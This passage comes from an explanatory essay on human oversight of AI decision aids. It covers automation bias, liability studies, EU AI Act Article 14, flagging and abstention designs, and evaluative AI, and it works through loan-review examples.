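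A reviewer who disagrees with the AI also has to worry about how her decision will look. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about an AI that had examined the same scan.

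| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were harsher when the AI had been right. They were not reliably more lenient when the AI had also missed the problem than when there was no AI. In the brain-bleed case, the penalty for disagreeing with the AI disappeared when jurors also learned how often its positive findings were wrong, and 49 percent sided with the patient. The same information made less difference in the cancer case.

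### Why a reviewer might follow the AI to protect herself

These verdicts give a radiologist a reason to accept the AI's findings even when she doubts them. In signal detection terms, they raise her criterion for rejecting a finding. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a brain bleed the AI flagged can harm her only through a lost lawsuit. Her chance of losing is 73 percent, compared with 56 percent if jurors ignored the AI, so the mistake is about 1.3 times as bad for her. With a d′ of 1.5, the earlier formula raises her best cut-off by ln(1.3)/1.5, or about 0.17. If she used to catch half of the AI's false alarms, she would now catch about 43 percent. She would overrely on the AI more often, even though she'd be just as good at reading scans.

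Her third option is to order another scan. This protects her if the AI was right and costs her little if it was wrong, because the patient or the insurer pays for it. She is also much less likely to be sued over an unnecessary scan than over a missed bleed. The result would be over-investigation, in which reviewers order further checks that are worth the cost only to themselves. The incentive is clear, but Bernstein and colleagues didn't test this directly, because every one of their radiologists had missed something, and they didn't observe any radiologist's behaviour.

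The loan officer's incentives are even more lopsided, because nobody finds out when a refusal was wrong. If she overrules a "decline" and the bakery defaults, the file will show that she went against the system's recommendation. If she doubts an "approve", she can ask for another year of accounts or send the file to a colleague, and the bakery has to wait. If a manager tells her she'll be personally liable for missed errors, she might therefore follow every refusal and investigate every approval, however well she can tell good advice from bad.

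Holding people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced their automation bias, but an officer who is accountable only for errors that are discovered has a different goal.

### When the AI seems responsible

Reviewers might also check less because they feel that the AI is responsible for the result. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this in an online experiment with 200 people (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and then gave their final answer. About half also saw an explanation of how the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and participants got no feedback on their accuracy.

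The study measured harmful reliance by counting "negative consultations", in which someone gives up a right first answer for a wrong one from the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call this overreliance, but they measure it as a share of the relevant cases rather than a count per person. People made an average of 1.0 harmful switches and only 0.6 helpful ones, so they got about 0.4 fewer answers right out of 12 than they would have without the AI's advice.

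After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to split the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches into several routes. Each number is the strength of the link between two measures when the others in the model are held constant.

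| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

The direct estimate is negative, meaning that among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, perhaps because they understood its reasoning well enough to spot mistakes. But people who found it more transparent tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. The two indirect estimates add up to 0.428, which outweighs the direct benefit.

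Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can backfire by increasing trust and shifting responsibility to the AI. Their experiment supports this less strongly than their statistical model suggests. They randomly assigned only the explanations. Getting explanations had a correlation of about 0.10 with each of trust, responsibility and harmful switches, which could easily be chance in a sample this size. Multiplying the model's estimates gives an even smaller effect of explanations on harmful switches, 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03.

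Participants rated the AI after making their decisions, so it is also unclear whether feeling less responsible led them to follow the AI or the reverse. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times might then say, accurately, that the AI was responsible for the outcome. One item on the scale even treats "responsibility" and "contribution" as the same thing.

People who found the AI transparent seem to have switched more often in general, rather than being particularly prone to harmful switches. Transparency's total association with helpful switches was 0.174, almost identical to the 0.173 for harmful ones. This looks more like a shift in criterion than a change in discrimination.

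### People who pass the buck

Some people may be more inclined than others to hand over decisions. Janis and Mann, who distinguished vigilance from hypervigilance, also described buck-passing, the habit of leaving decisions to someone else. A later questionnaire measures it with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, gave this questionnaire to 810 volunteers and had them sort ten statements about food into facts and myths. For each statement, participants could answer alone or ask to see ChatGPT's verdict, and then its explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on four of the ten.

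People who scored high on buck-passing looked at the verdict 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who scored low. Each extra point on the 12-point scale went with 9 percent higher odds of reporting more reliance on the AI, so a six-point difference went with odds about 1.7 times as high (1.09⁶). Buck-passers also spent less time on the explanations they opened, about 0.4 seconds less per point, when the average was 14 seconds. People who scored high on vigilance spent longer on them, while hypervigilance made no detectable difference.

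These differences are small. After Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the link between buck-passing and looking at the verdict was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). Accuracy didn't differ between decision-making styles. The researchers also didn't measure how often people followed wrong verdicts, or ask who people thought was responsible for the answers. Asking for a second opinion isn't necessarily passing the buck, since people who realize they know little about nutrition have a good reason to do it. For these reasons, a bank shouldn't use this questionnaire to screen its reviewers.

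The evidence that people hand responsibility to an AI, and check less as a result, is suggestive at best. Matschak and colleagues recommend reminding people that the final decision is theirs, but stressing people's responsibility didn't improve their choices in Kupfer's hiring experiment.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that they make matters worse. In his view, people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, so the policies don't prevent harm. But because a person is formally in charge, agencies feel safe adopting flawed algorithms, and they and their suppliers can escape responsibility for the results.

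Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The burden of proof would then fall on the institution that wants the system rather than on the employee who has to watch it.

Green's first step is too pessimistic as a general claim. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected far more wrong answers when they received pay and feedback, and people in the meal experiment caught more errors when they had to think first. But the proposal doesn't depend on people always failing. If oversight works in some settings and not in others, an agency should have to find out whether it works in its own.

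The main reply is that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including treating people with dignity and giving them someone to hold accountable. In many cases, European data protection law already gives people the right to have a human look at an important automated decision and to contest it. Even Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

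This is a good reason to have a responsible person, but not to make that person watch everything. If the bakery's owner appeals, an officer can reopen that one file and take the time to read it, and the owner can tell her about the second shop that the summary left out. Appeals don't catch loans that the bank should have refused, since nobody appeals an approval. Someone senior can answer for the decision to buy the scoring system without seeing any applications. Green's objection applies mainly when an institution points to a reviewer as proof that its system is safe.

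### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act takes a middle position. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, and it puts the first duty on the companies that develop them. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts. Those who oversee it must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

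- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

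Article 14 therefore requires developers to make oversight possible, rather than requiring reviewers to be constantly alert. Its weak point is the clause on automation bias, because a developer might try to satisfy it with a warning banner, and there is little evidence that such banners improve decisions.

The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The bakery's application would probably be covered if the owner borrowed in her own name, but not if the borrower was a company. None of these duties apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

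### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

It is fair to blame a reviewer for a missed error only if she had a real chance to catch it, which requires enough time. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a bank sends her 120 files a day, the bank has decided that most of them won't get one, whatever it instructs her to do. The AI Act's list of competence, training, authority and support doesn't include time, although one could argue that support covers it.

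She also needs information that could reveal the error. If she sees only the system's summary of the bakery's accounts, she can't answer for what it leaves out. And she needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. An officer who can accept a recommendation with one click, but has to write a page and get a manager's signature to reject it, has little choice. The same is true of an officer whose bonus falls whenever a loan she approved against the system's advice goes bad.

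Even with all of this, she will miss errors. In the earlier example, an officer who used the cut-off that was best for the bank still missed about half of the errors when 5 percent of the recommendations were wrong. Disciplining her for each miss would punish her for doing what the bank should want, and would teach her to reject more good advice. It would be fairer to compare her rates of caught errors and false rejections with those of other officers reviewing the same files under the same conditions. If she never opened the accounts, she should answer for that. The errors that careful officers still miss are a predictable result of the system and working conditions the bank chose, so the bank should answer for them.

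## Designs that direct attention to the cases that need it

A bank that can't afford to check every file thoroughly can choose in advance which ones to check that way. Software can mark important cases without recommending a decision, or withhold its advice when its confidence is low. The bank can also let the AI decide some cases without human review, or reserve time-consuming steps for files above a certain level of risk.

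### A fixed budget of attention

Suppose the bank also uses its scoring system for small personal loans, which are quicker to check than the bakery's application. An officer has 480 minutes to review 600 recommendations, and 5 percent of them, or 30, are wrong. If she gives every file the same time, each gets 48 seconds. Assume that a ten-second glance catches 10 percent of errors, a 48-second look 35 percent and a four-minute check 80 percent. By giving every file 48 seconds, she catches 10.5 of the 30 errors on average.

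Now suppose the software flags 72 files that contain 60 percent of the errors. The officer spends four minutes on each flagged file and on 20 others that the bank picks at random. She glances at the rest.

| Files | Minutes | Errors present | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 flagged | 288 | 18 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 20 random audits | 80 | about 0.5 | about 0.4 | about 220 |
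| 508 others | about 85 | about 11.5 | about 1.2 | about 73 |
| All 600, with flags | about 453 | 30 | about 16 | about 28 |
| All 600, equal review | 480 | 30 | 10.5 | about 46 |

She catches about 50 percent more errors, with 27 minutes to spare. All these rates are assumed, and the result depends on them. If a 48-second look caught more than 53 percent of errors, giving every case equal time would catch more. The bank can measure the catch rates with seeded errors before it changes anything.

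Flags also give the officer a reason to treat some files with more suspicion than others, which a banner above every file can't do. A quarter of the flagged recommendations are wrong, compared with 5 percent overall. With a d′ of 1.5, the earlier formula lowers her best cut-off on flagged files by about 1.2, however serious each kind of error is.

### Flagging a decision without giving advice

The strongest evidence that asking for attention can work comes from a chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2025). About 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals and including 36 with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. In the rest, they played without help.

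*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' own account of the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing the best move improved the immediate decision most, but players then made more mistakes on later moves and took longer over them. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the suggested moves without calculating.

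When the AI only marked the moment without showing the best move, players slowed down and thought more carefully. Their immediate decisions improved less than when they saw the best move, but their later moves also improved. Expert players got over 70 percent of the benefit of advice this way, while weaker players got less and often needed more explicit help.

These signals were requests for more attention, like a high-alert intervention, but they came only at a few moments, which a very strong chess program had picked. This is good evidence that asking for attention doesn't always backfire. The request may not explain the whole effect, though, because telling a player that a position is critical also hints that there is something to find.

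The experiment differs from the loan officer's job in two ways. Players who received only a signal had no recommendation to follow, so their results don't measure how well people catch an AI's errors. The chess program was also much better than the players at judging which moments mattered. A scoring system can't flag its own mistakes as reliably, because it would have avoided many of them if it had detected them.

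INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a loan officer who gets used to following correct recommendations might struggle with a similar file that has no recommendation. That is plausible, but chess moves depend on one another more than loan files do. A chess player who follows a suggestion has to continue from the resulting position, whereas accepting advice on one loan file doesn't make the next one harder to read.

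### Advice that suits the person who has to continue

Another chess experiment suggests a reason besides lost concentration why people may play worse after good advice. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, argue that the best move for a perfect player may lead to a position that an ordinary player can't handle. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people of different strengths would play and how their games would end.

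For each possible move, the model estimates

gain = expected result after the move, if the player then continues alone − expected result if the player chooses the move

The AI recommends the move with the largest gain. A standard chess program instead recommends the move that would be best if the player made no later mistakes.

In simulations of a single intervention, this approach beat the standard program at every level tested, by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400. When the AI intervened often, the standard program's moves were better because the player played less of the game alone.

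Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 games. Each game started just after a move by the standard program, the model of human play, or their own system, which chooses moves to suit the player. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after their system's moves than after either alternative. The strongest players did no better after its moves than after the standard program's.

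The researchers made the first move for these players, so none of them had chosen to skip the thinking behind it. Weaker players still had more trouble after the standard program's move. Some of the decline that Poulidis and colleagues found may therefore have come from unfamiliar positions rather than laziness. But Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would help in ordinary games.

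An assistant also has to choose when to step in. If it can help only once, the best moment is the one with the largest gain, but it can identify that moment only in hindsight. During a game, it has to decide whether the current gain is worth more than saving the intervention for later, which is known as an optimal stopping problem. In the simulations with several interventions, the assistant followed a simpler rule and stepped in whenever the expected gain passed a threshold. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully solve the timing problem.

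The bank has a similar problem if files arrive throughout the day. An officer who uses all her checking time before lunch has none left for a riskier file at four o'clock. The bank could set a risk threshold for checking files based on past days, and lower it in the afternoon if she still has time.

### Letting the AI abstain

Developers usually want an AI to abstain, or give no advice on a case, when its answer would be unreliable. The loan officer would then see a blank space above the file instead of a wrong recommendation she might have followed, and she would know that she has to work out the answer herself.

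Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system. The 455 people in their analysis made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For some participants, the AI abstained on two of the first six decisions. The instructions had told them it would advise when it judged its input useful. The other participants received advice every time. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

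| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: switched to the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants: switched to the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Other participants: mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The self-rated experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. They accepted more advice after the AI had sometimes abstained, while the other 340 accepted less, though not significantly. People's ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers didn't.

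Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7 percent of the time early in the session and 41.4 percent later. Among those whose AI abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6 to 67.2 percent.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own view. Their statistical model supports this only in part, because lower mental burden accounts for about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed. They also measured burden after the decisions, so accepting more advice may have made the task feel easier.

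Another difference between the groups is that in cases where one got no advice, the other got a recommendation to choose a particular good option, even if they had already chosen another good one. Such pointless corrections might make people less receptive, but Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who had encountered more disagreement weren't less likely to accept later advice.

A bigger limitation for anyone worried about overreliance is that the AI's advice was always right. Self-rated experts whose AI abstained gave more accurate final answers, relative to the other participants, but the results would have looked the same if they had simply become less critical of the advice and accepted more of it. The experiment therefore can't show whether abstention helps people tell good advice from bad.

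The AI also withheld advice at random, which let the researchers study how people react to occasionally getting no advice, separately from the effect of better advice. The study therefore doesn't show how much it would help to choose the cases in which the AI withholds advice. Agarwal and Moehring's work with radiologists gives a reason to think that an AI should do so when its prediction is uncertain.

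### Dividing cases between the AI and the person

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, or both. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each reading with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

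The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and the best combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. Yet seeing the AI's estimates didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

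The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have a condition, but less accurate when the estimate was in the middle of the range. Offering extra pay for accuracy didn't significantly change the results, so a simple lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence:

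log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate is if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. An ideal reader would set b and d to 1 and count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists behaved as though b were 0.26 and d were 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

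Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks this patient has a 40 percent chance of having it. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives an estimate of 40 percent. This adds no new information, so she should stay at 40 percent.

The AI's estimate raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, which makes its evidence appear six times as likely if the patient has the condition as if the patient does not. If she treated this as new evidence and gave it full weight, she would multiply her own odds of 2:3 by 6 and reach 80 percent. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she gives the AI little weight but still reaches about 53 percent, so its uncertain estimate moves her from "probably not" to "probably".

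An officer could make the same mistake if she noticed the bakery's high debt and then counted the system's recommendation to decline as a second reason to refuse, when the system had relied on the same debt. Paying closer attention to the debt and the recommendation wouldn't help unless she asked what the recommendation was based on.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the cases, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, it was best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Having a radiologist decide with the AI's help was rarely best, although it would have been best for many more patients if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly.

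In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described a related result for fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, fact-checkers who saw its estimate did worse than the AI would have done alone. They mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists mainly underrated the AI's.

An invented example shows how a bank could gain from dividing cases. Suppose the scoring system is confident on 800 of 1,000 files.

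| | 800 confident files | 200 uncertain files | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides everything with the AI's advice | 96% right | 76% right | 920 |
| AI decides confident files, officer decides the rest alone | 98% right | 80% right | 944 |

Dividing the cases produces 24 more right decisions and leaves the officer with 200 files instead of 1,000. She could then spend five times as long on each, which might improve her accuracy.

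The gain depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its accuracy. If a group of applicants is missing from the training data, the system may be wrong about them with high confidence, and no officer will see their files. The gain also depends on the officer judging the uncertain files more accurately than the system does.

Joint review could still work. Agarwal and colleagues tested radiologists who had seen 50 example cases with the AI's estimates, and better training might reduce the mistakes. Moehring also suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using. The bank could use a system that looks for unusual patterns in years of transactions while the officer judges the business plan, rather than one that reads the same summary she does.

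### Adding friction above a risk threshold

The bank could reserve forcing steps for risky files, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, instead of handing over whole cases. An officer might accept most recommendations with one click, but have to record her own answer first when the risk is high.

Using the same symbols as before, with p for the chance that a recommendation is wrong, a forcing step is worth adding when

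p × extra errors caught × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × extra right advice rejected × cost of a false rejection + cost of the time

Suppose the step has the same effect as in the meal experiment, so officers reject about 16 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 5 points more of the right advice. A miss costs $2,000, a false rejection costs $300 and the step takes $2 worth of time. The condition becomes

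p × 0.16 × $2,000 > (1 − p) × 0.05 × $300 + $2

This holds when p is above about 5 percent. The 600 personal loans then show why it matters where the bank adds the step:

| Where the bank adds the step | Chance the advice is wrong | Gain or loss per file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all 600 files | 5% | −$0.25 | −$150 |
| Only on the 72 flagged files | 25% | +$66.75 | about +$4,800 |
| Only on the 528 other files | 2.3% | about −$9.40 | about −$5,000 |

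If the bank tested the forcing step on every file, it would find an average effect near zero, because the step would help on the flagged files and do almost exactly as much harm on the others. The bank would conclude that forcing doesn't work, but an average near zero is a poor reason to abandon a forcing step before checking whether it helps with a particular kind of file.

Risk should include the amount of money at stake as well as the chance of an error. If a miss costs $20,000 and the other figures stay the same, the step is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.5 percent. So a large loan may be worth checking again even when the system is nearly always right about such loans, while a $500 loan may not be, even when the system's confidence is low.

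The bank will be tempted to lower the threshold for flagging files after every embarrassing mistake. If it flagged 300 of the 600 files, checking each for four minutes would take 1,200 minutes, and the officer would have to choose which flags to ignore. Hospital staff face the same problem when most of their alarms need no action.

### What happens when the flags are poor?

The officer catches 16 errors in the original budget because the flagged files contain 60 percent of them. If the software flagged files at random, the 72 flagged files would contain only 12 percent of the errors, or 3.6. She would catch about 6 errors in all, fewer than the 10.5 she would catch by treating every file alike.

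If s is the share of errors in the flagged files, the number she catches is

30 × [0.8 × s + 0.127 × (1 − s)]

The 0.127 is the average catch rate on unflagged files, allowing for the 20 audits.

| Share of errors in the 72 flagged files | Flagged files that are wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | about 16 |
| 45% | about 19% | about 13 |
| 33% | about 14% | about 10.5, the same as equal review |
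| 12%, as with random flags | 5% | about 6 |

The flags have to mark errors nearly three times as often as chance just to match reviewing every file equally, because reviewing the flagged files takes so much time away from the others. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, found that timing mattered in a similar way in simulated chess, where one well-timed move from a stronger program helped more than five at random moments.

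Poor flags can also increase false rejections. If only 5 percent of the flagged recommendations are wrong, the officer has no more reason to doubt them than any others, but she may assume that a flag means something is wrong and reject good advice.

A bank could flag cases where the system is uncertain, a second model disagrees, the applicant is unusual, or earlier audits found similar mistakes. Flags based only on uncertainty will miss cases where the system is confident but wrong. The bank should test its flags on past files with known answers, since a flag that sounds sensible may still miss most errors.

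People's responses to flags may also change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They might have learned when to trust the AI, or begun to check its findings less carefully. Either change would lower the rejection rate, so a bank that saw a similar fall would need to test whether its officers were still catching wrong flags.

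### Why unflagged files need random audits

In the budget example, random audits take 80 minutes a day and catch only one error every two or three days. Using those 80 minutes to review another 20 flagged files would catch about four errors a day, if the software could find more that were equally risky.

But without audits, the bank would learn about errors mainly from the files it had already flagged. It might see its officers catch 14 errors a day in those files and conclude that the flags worked, without knowing whether another 12 or 50 had got through. The absence of a flag may also reassure the officer. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it predicted no clot, compared with 84 percent when it flagged one. Their agreement may be reasonable, but it means people seldom correct the AI on cases it hasn't flagged.

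The bank can learn little from one day's 20 audits, but after 20 working days it will have 400. If the flags still capture 60 percent of the errors, those 400 files should contain about 9 errors, of which the officer will find about 7. If the flags have become no better than chance, the files should contain about 20 errors, and she should find about 16. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, so the bank would probably notice within a month that something had gone wrong.

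The audits have to be random, because officers who choose which unflagged files to check will look where they already expect problems and may never discover a new kind of error. The bank could also mix the 20 audit files with the 72 flagged ones and not tell the officer which are which. About 20 percent of the 92 recommendations would be wrong, so she would still have good reason to check each one, and she couldn't rush the audits on the assumption that unflagged files are safe.

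The other 508 files get ten seconds each. That is enough time to notice a missing page or an absurd loan amount but not to judge an application, so the bank shouldn't record it as a review.

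## Designs that keep people thinking at a bearable cost

The officer now has four minutes for each of the 92 files chosen for a thorough check, but she might spend that time collecting reasons to agree with the system, as people sometimes do after noticing a conflict. The bank can make this less likely by changing what she sees. It can also reorganise her day so that she has some attention left for the last file.

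### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends who give advice. Bluster tells you the right answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they'd prefer, only three chose Bluster. Miller thinks most decision software behaves like Bluster but should behave like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

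With such a tool, the loan officer would form a hunch about the bakery's file without seeing "decline" above it. She'd look at the evidence for and against her hunch, and then do the same for the other option. According to research that Miller cites, experts work in a similar way, using intuition to narrow down the options and then looking for evidence about each one. Miller wants software to stop people from fixing on one option, but not to suppress System 1, which often serves experts well. Having the alternative on the screen should make decoupling easier.

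Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. The bakery's $40,000 loan fits that description better than a queue of 600 small personal loans does.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool using a measure called weight of evidence:

weight = log(how common a feature is when the option is true / how common it is when the option is false)

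Suppose 60 percent of bakeries that defaulted had low cash reserves when they applied, compared with 20 percent of those that repaid. Low reserves are then three times as common among defaulters, so their weight is log(3), or about 1.1 in favour of default. If rising sales are half as common among defaulters, their weight is log(0.5), or about −0.7. For a bakery with both features, the weights add up to about 0.4, which means the combination is about 1.5 times as common among defaulters if the features are independent.

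An officer could easily misread this as meaning that default is likely. The evidence favours default, but if only 10 percent of bakeries default, it raises the chance to just 14 percent. Le and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by using data with equal numbers of houses in each price range. A bank would have to show the usual default rate for bakeries next to the evidence.

### What happened when people used it

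Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses. Two of the three groups never saw the AI's answer, so the researchers counted how often those groups' answers matched it.

| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right | d′ (arithmetic) |
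|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.3 |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.1 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.6 |

Showing people only the evidence behind a recommendation, without the recommendation itself, mostly made their answers differ from the AI's more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who saw evidence about every price were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They also estimated probabilities more accurately and took no longer.

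The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If officers changed their decisions as much as these participants did, and 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, they would catch about 10 more errors but reject about 63 more correct recommendations. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether people shown the evidence judged better than they would have on their own.

Misleading evidence remained a problem. In a follow-up where participants explained their choices, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high.

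Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group, the evaluative group, had to click to see the evidence for and against. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the truth, so 0 is perfect and always saying "50 percent" scores 0.25. The evaluative group scored 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences weren't significant, but there was no sign of a benefit. The evaluative group also took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than the other two groups.

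Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both sides of the evidence every time. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. The evidence may have replaced some of their own examination of the case, as a recommendation can.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who got only a recommendation, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. Over 1,000 files, that difference would add more than five hours.

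Professionals under time pressure may do better with a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 medical providers decide whether injured children in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A running summary of the patient's condition followed by a recommendation significantly improved their decisions, raising the odds of a correct one by about 80 percent compared with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve decisions, but the difference between the two designs wasn't significant either.

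The recommendation came at the end, when many of the providers had already answered. They changed 15 of 66 wrong answers to the right one when the recommendation was correct, but changed only 2 of 31 right answers when the recommendation was wrong. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the providers could tell good advice from bad.

The case for evaluative AI is therefore strongest when a recommendation would stop people from looking at alternatives. It is weak when people can already judge the advice or won't open the evidence.

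### Questions, gaps and contrasts

An AI can also ask a question instead of giving an answer. For example, rather than "decline because of low income", the officer might see "Does the income figure include every shop the bakery owns?" She has to look in the accounts to answer it. Danry and colleagues tested assessments phrased as questions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that these improved people's judgment more than causal explanations or no feedback did.

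The Reflection Machine takes this further by basing its questions on the decision-maker's own analysis as well as the data. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke explain that it makes no recommendations. They contrast it with evaluative AI, where the software usually produces the evidence without the person's input. They argue that the Reflection Machine keeps people engaged, but report no trial of it.

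A small trial found no clear benefit from asking people questions when they also saw the AI's answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people made decisions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. After seeing a wrong suggestion, they gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46 percent), about the same rate at which they corrected wrong answers after seeing a right suggestion (200 of 481, or 42 percent).

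Eighteen of these people then got AI-generated questions meant to make them reflect, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Chen and colleagues had also rated the questions as the most demanding of their six designs. The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a useful effect.

The scoring system is also unlikely to generate a question about the bakery's second shop if that shop isn't in its data. A fixed list of questions written by experienced officers might work better, at least until their colleagues get used to it and click through without thinking.

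Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to get people to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments by de Jong and colleagues, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. An AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial explanation that left people to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

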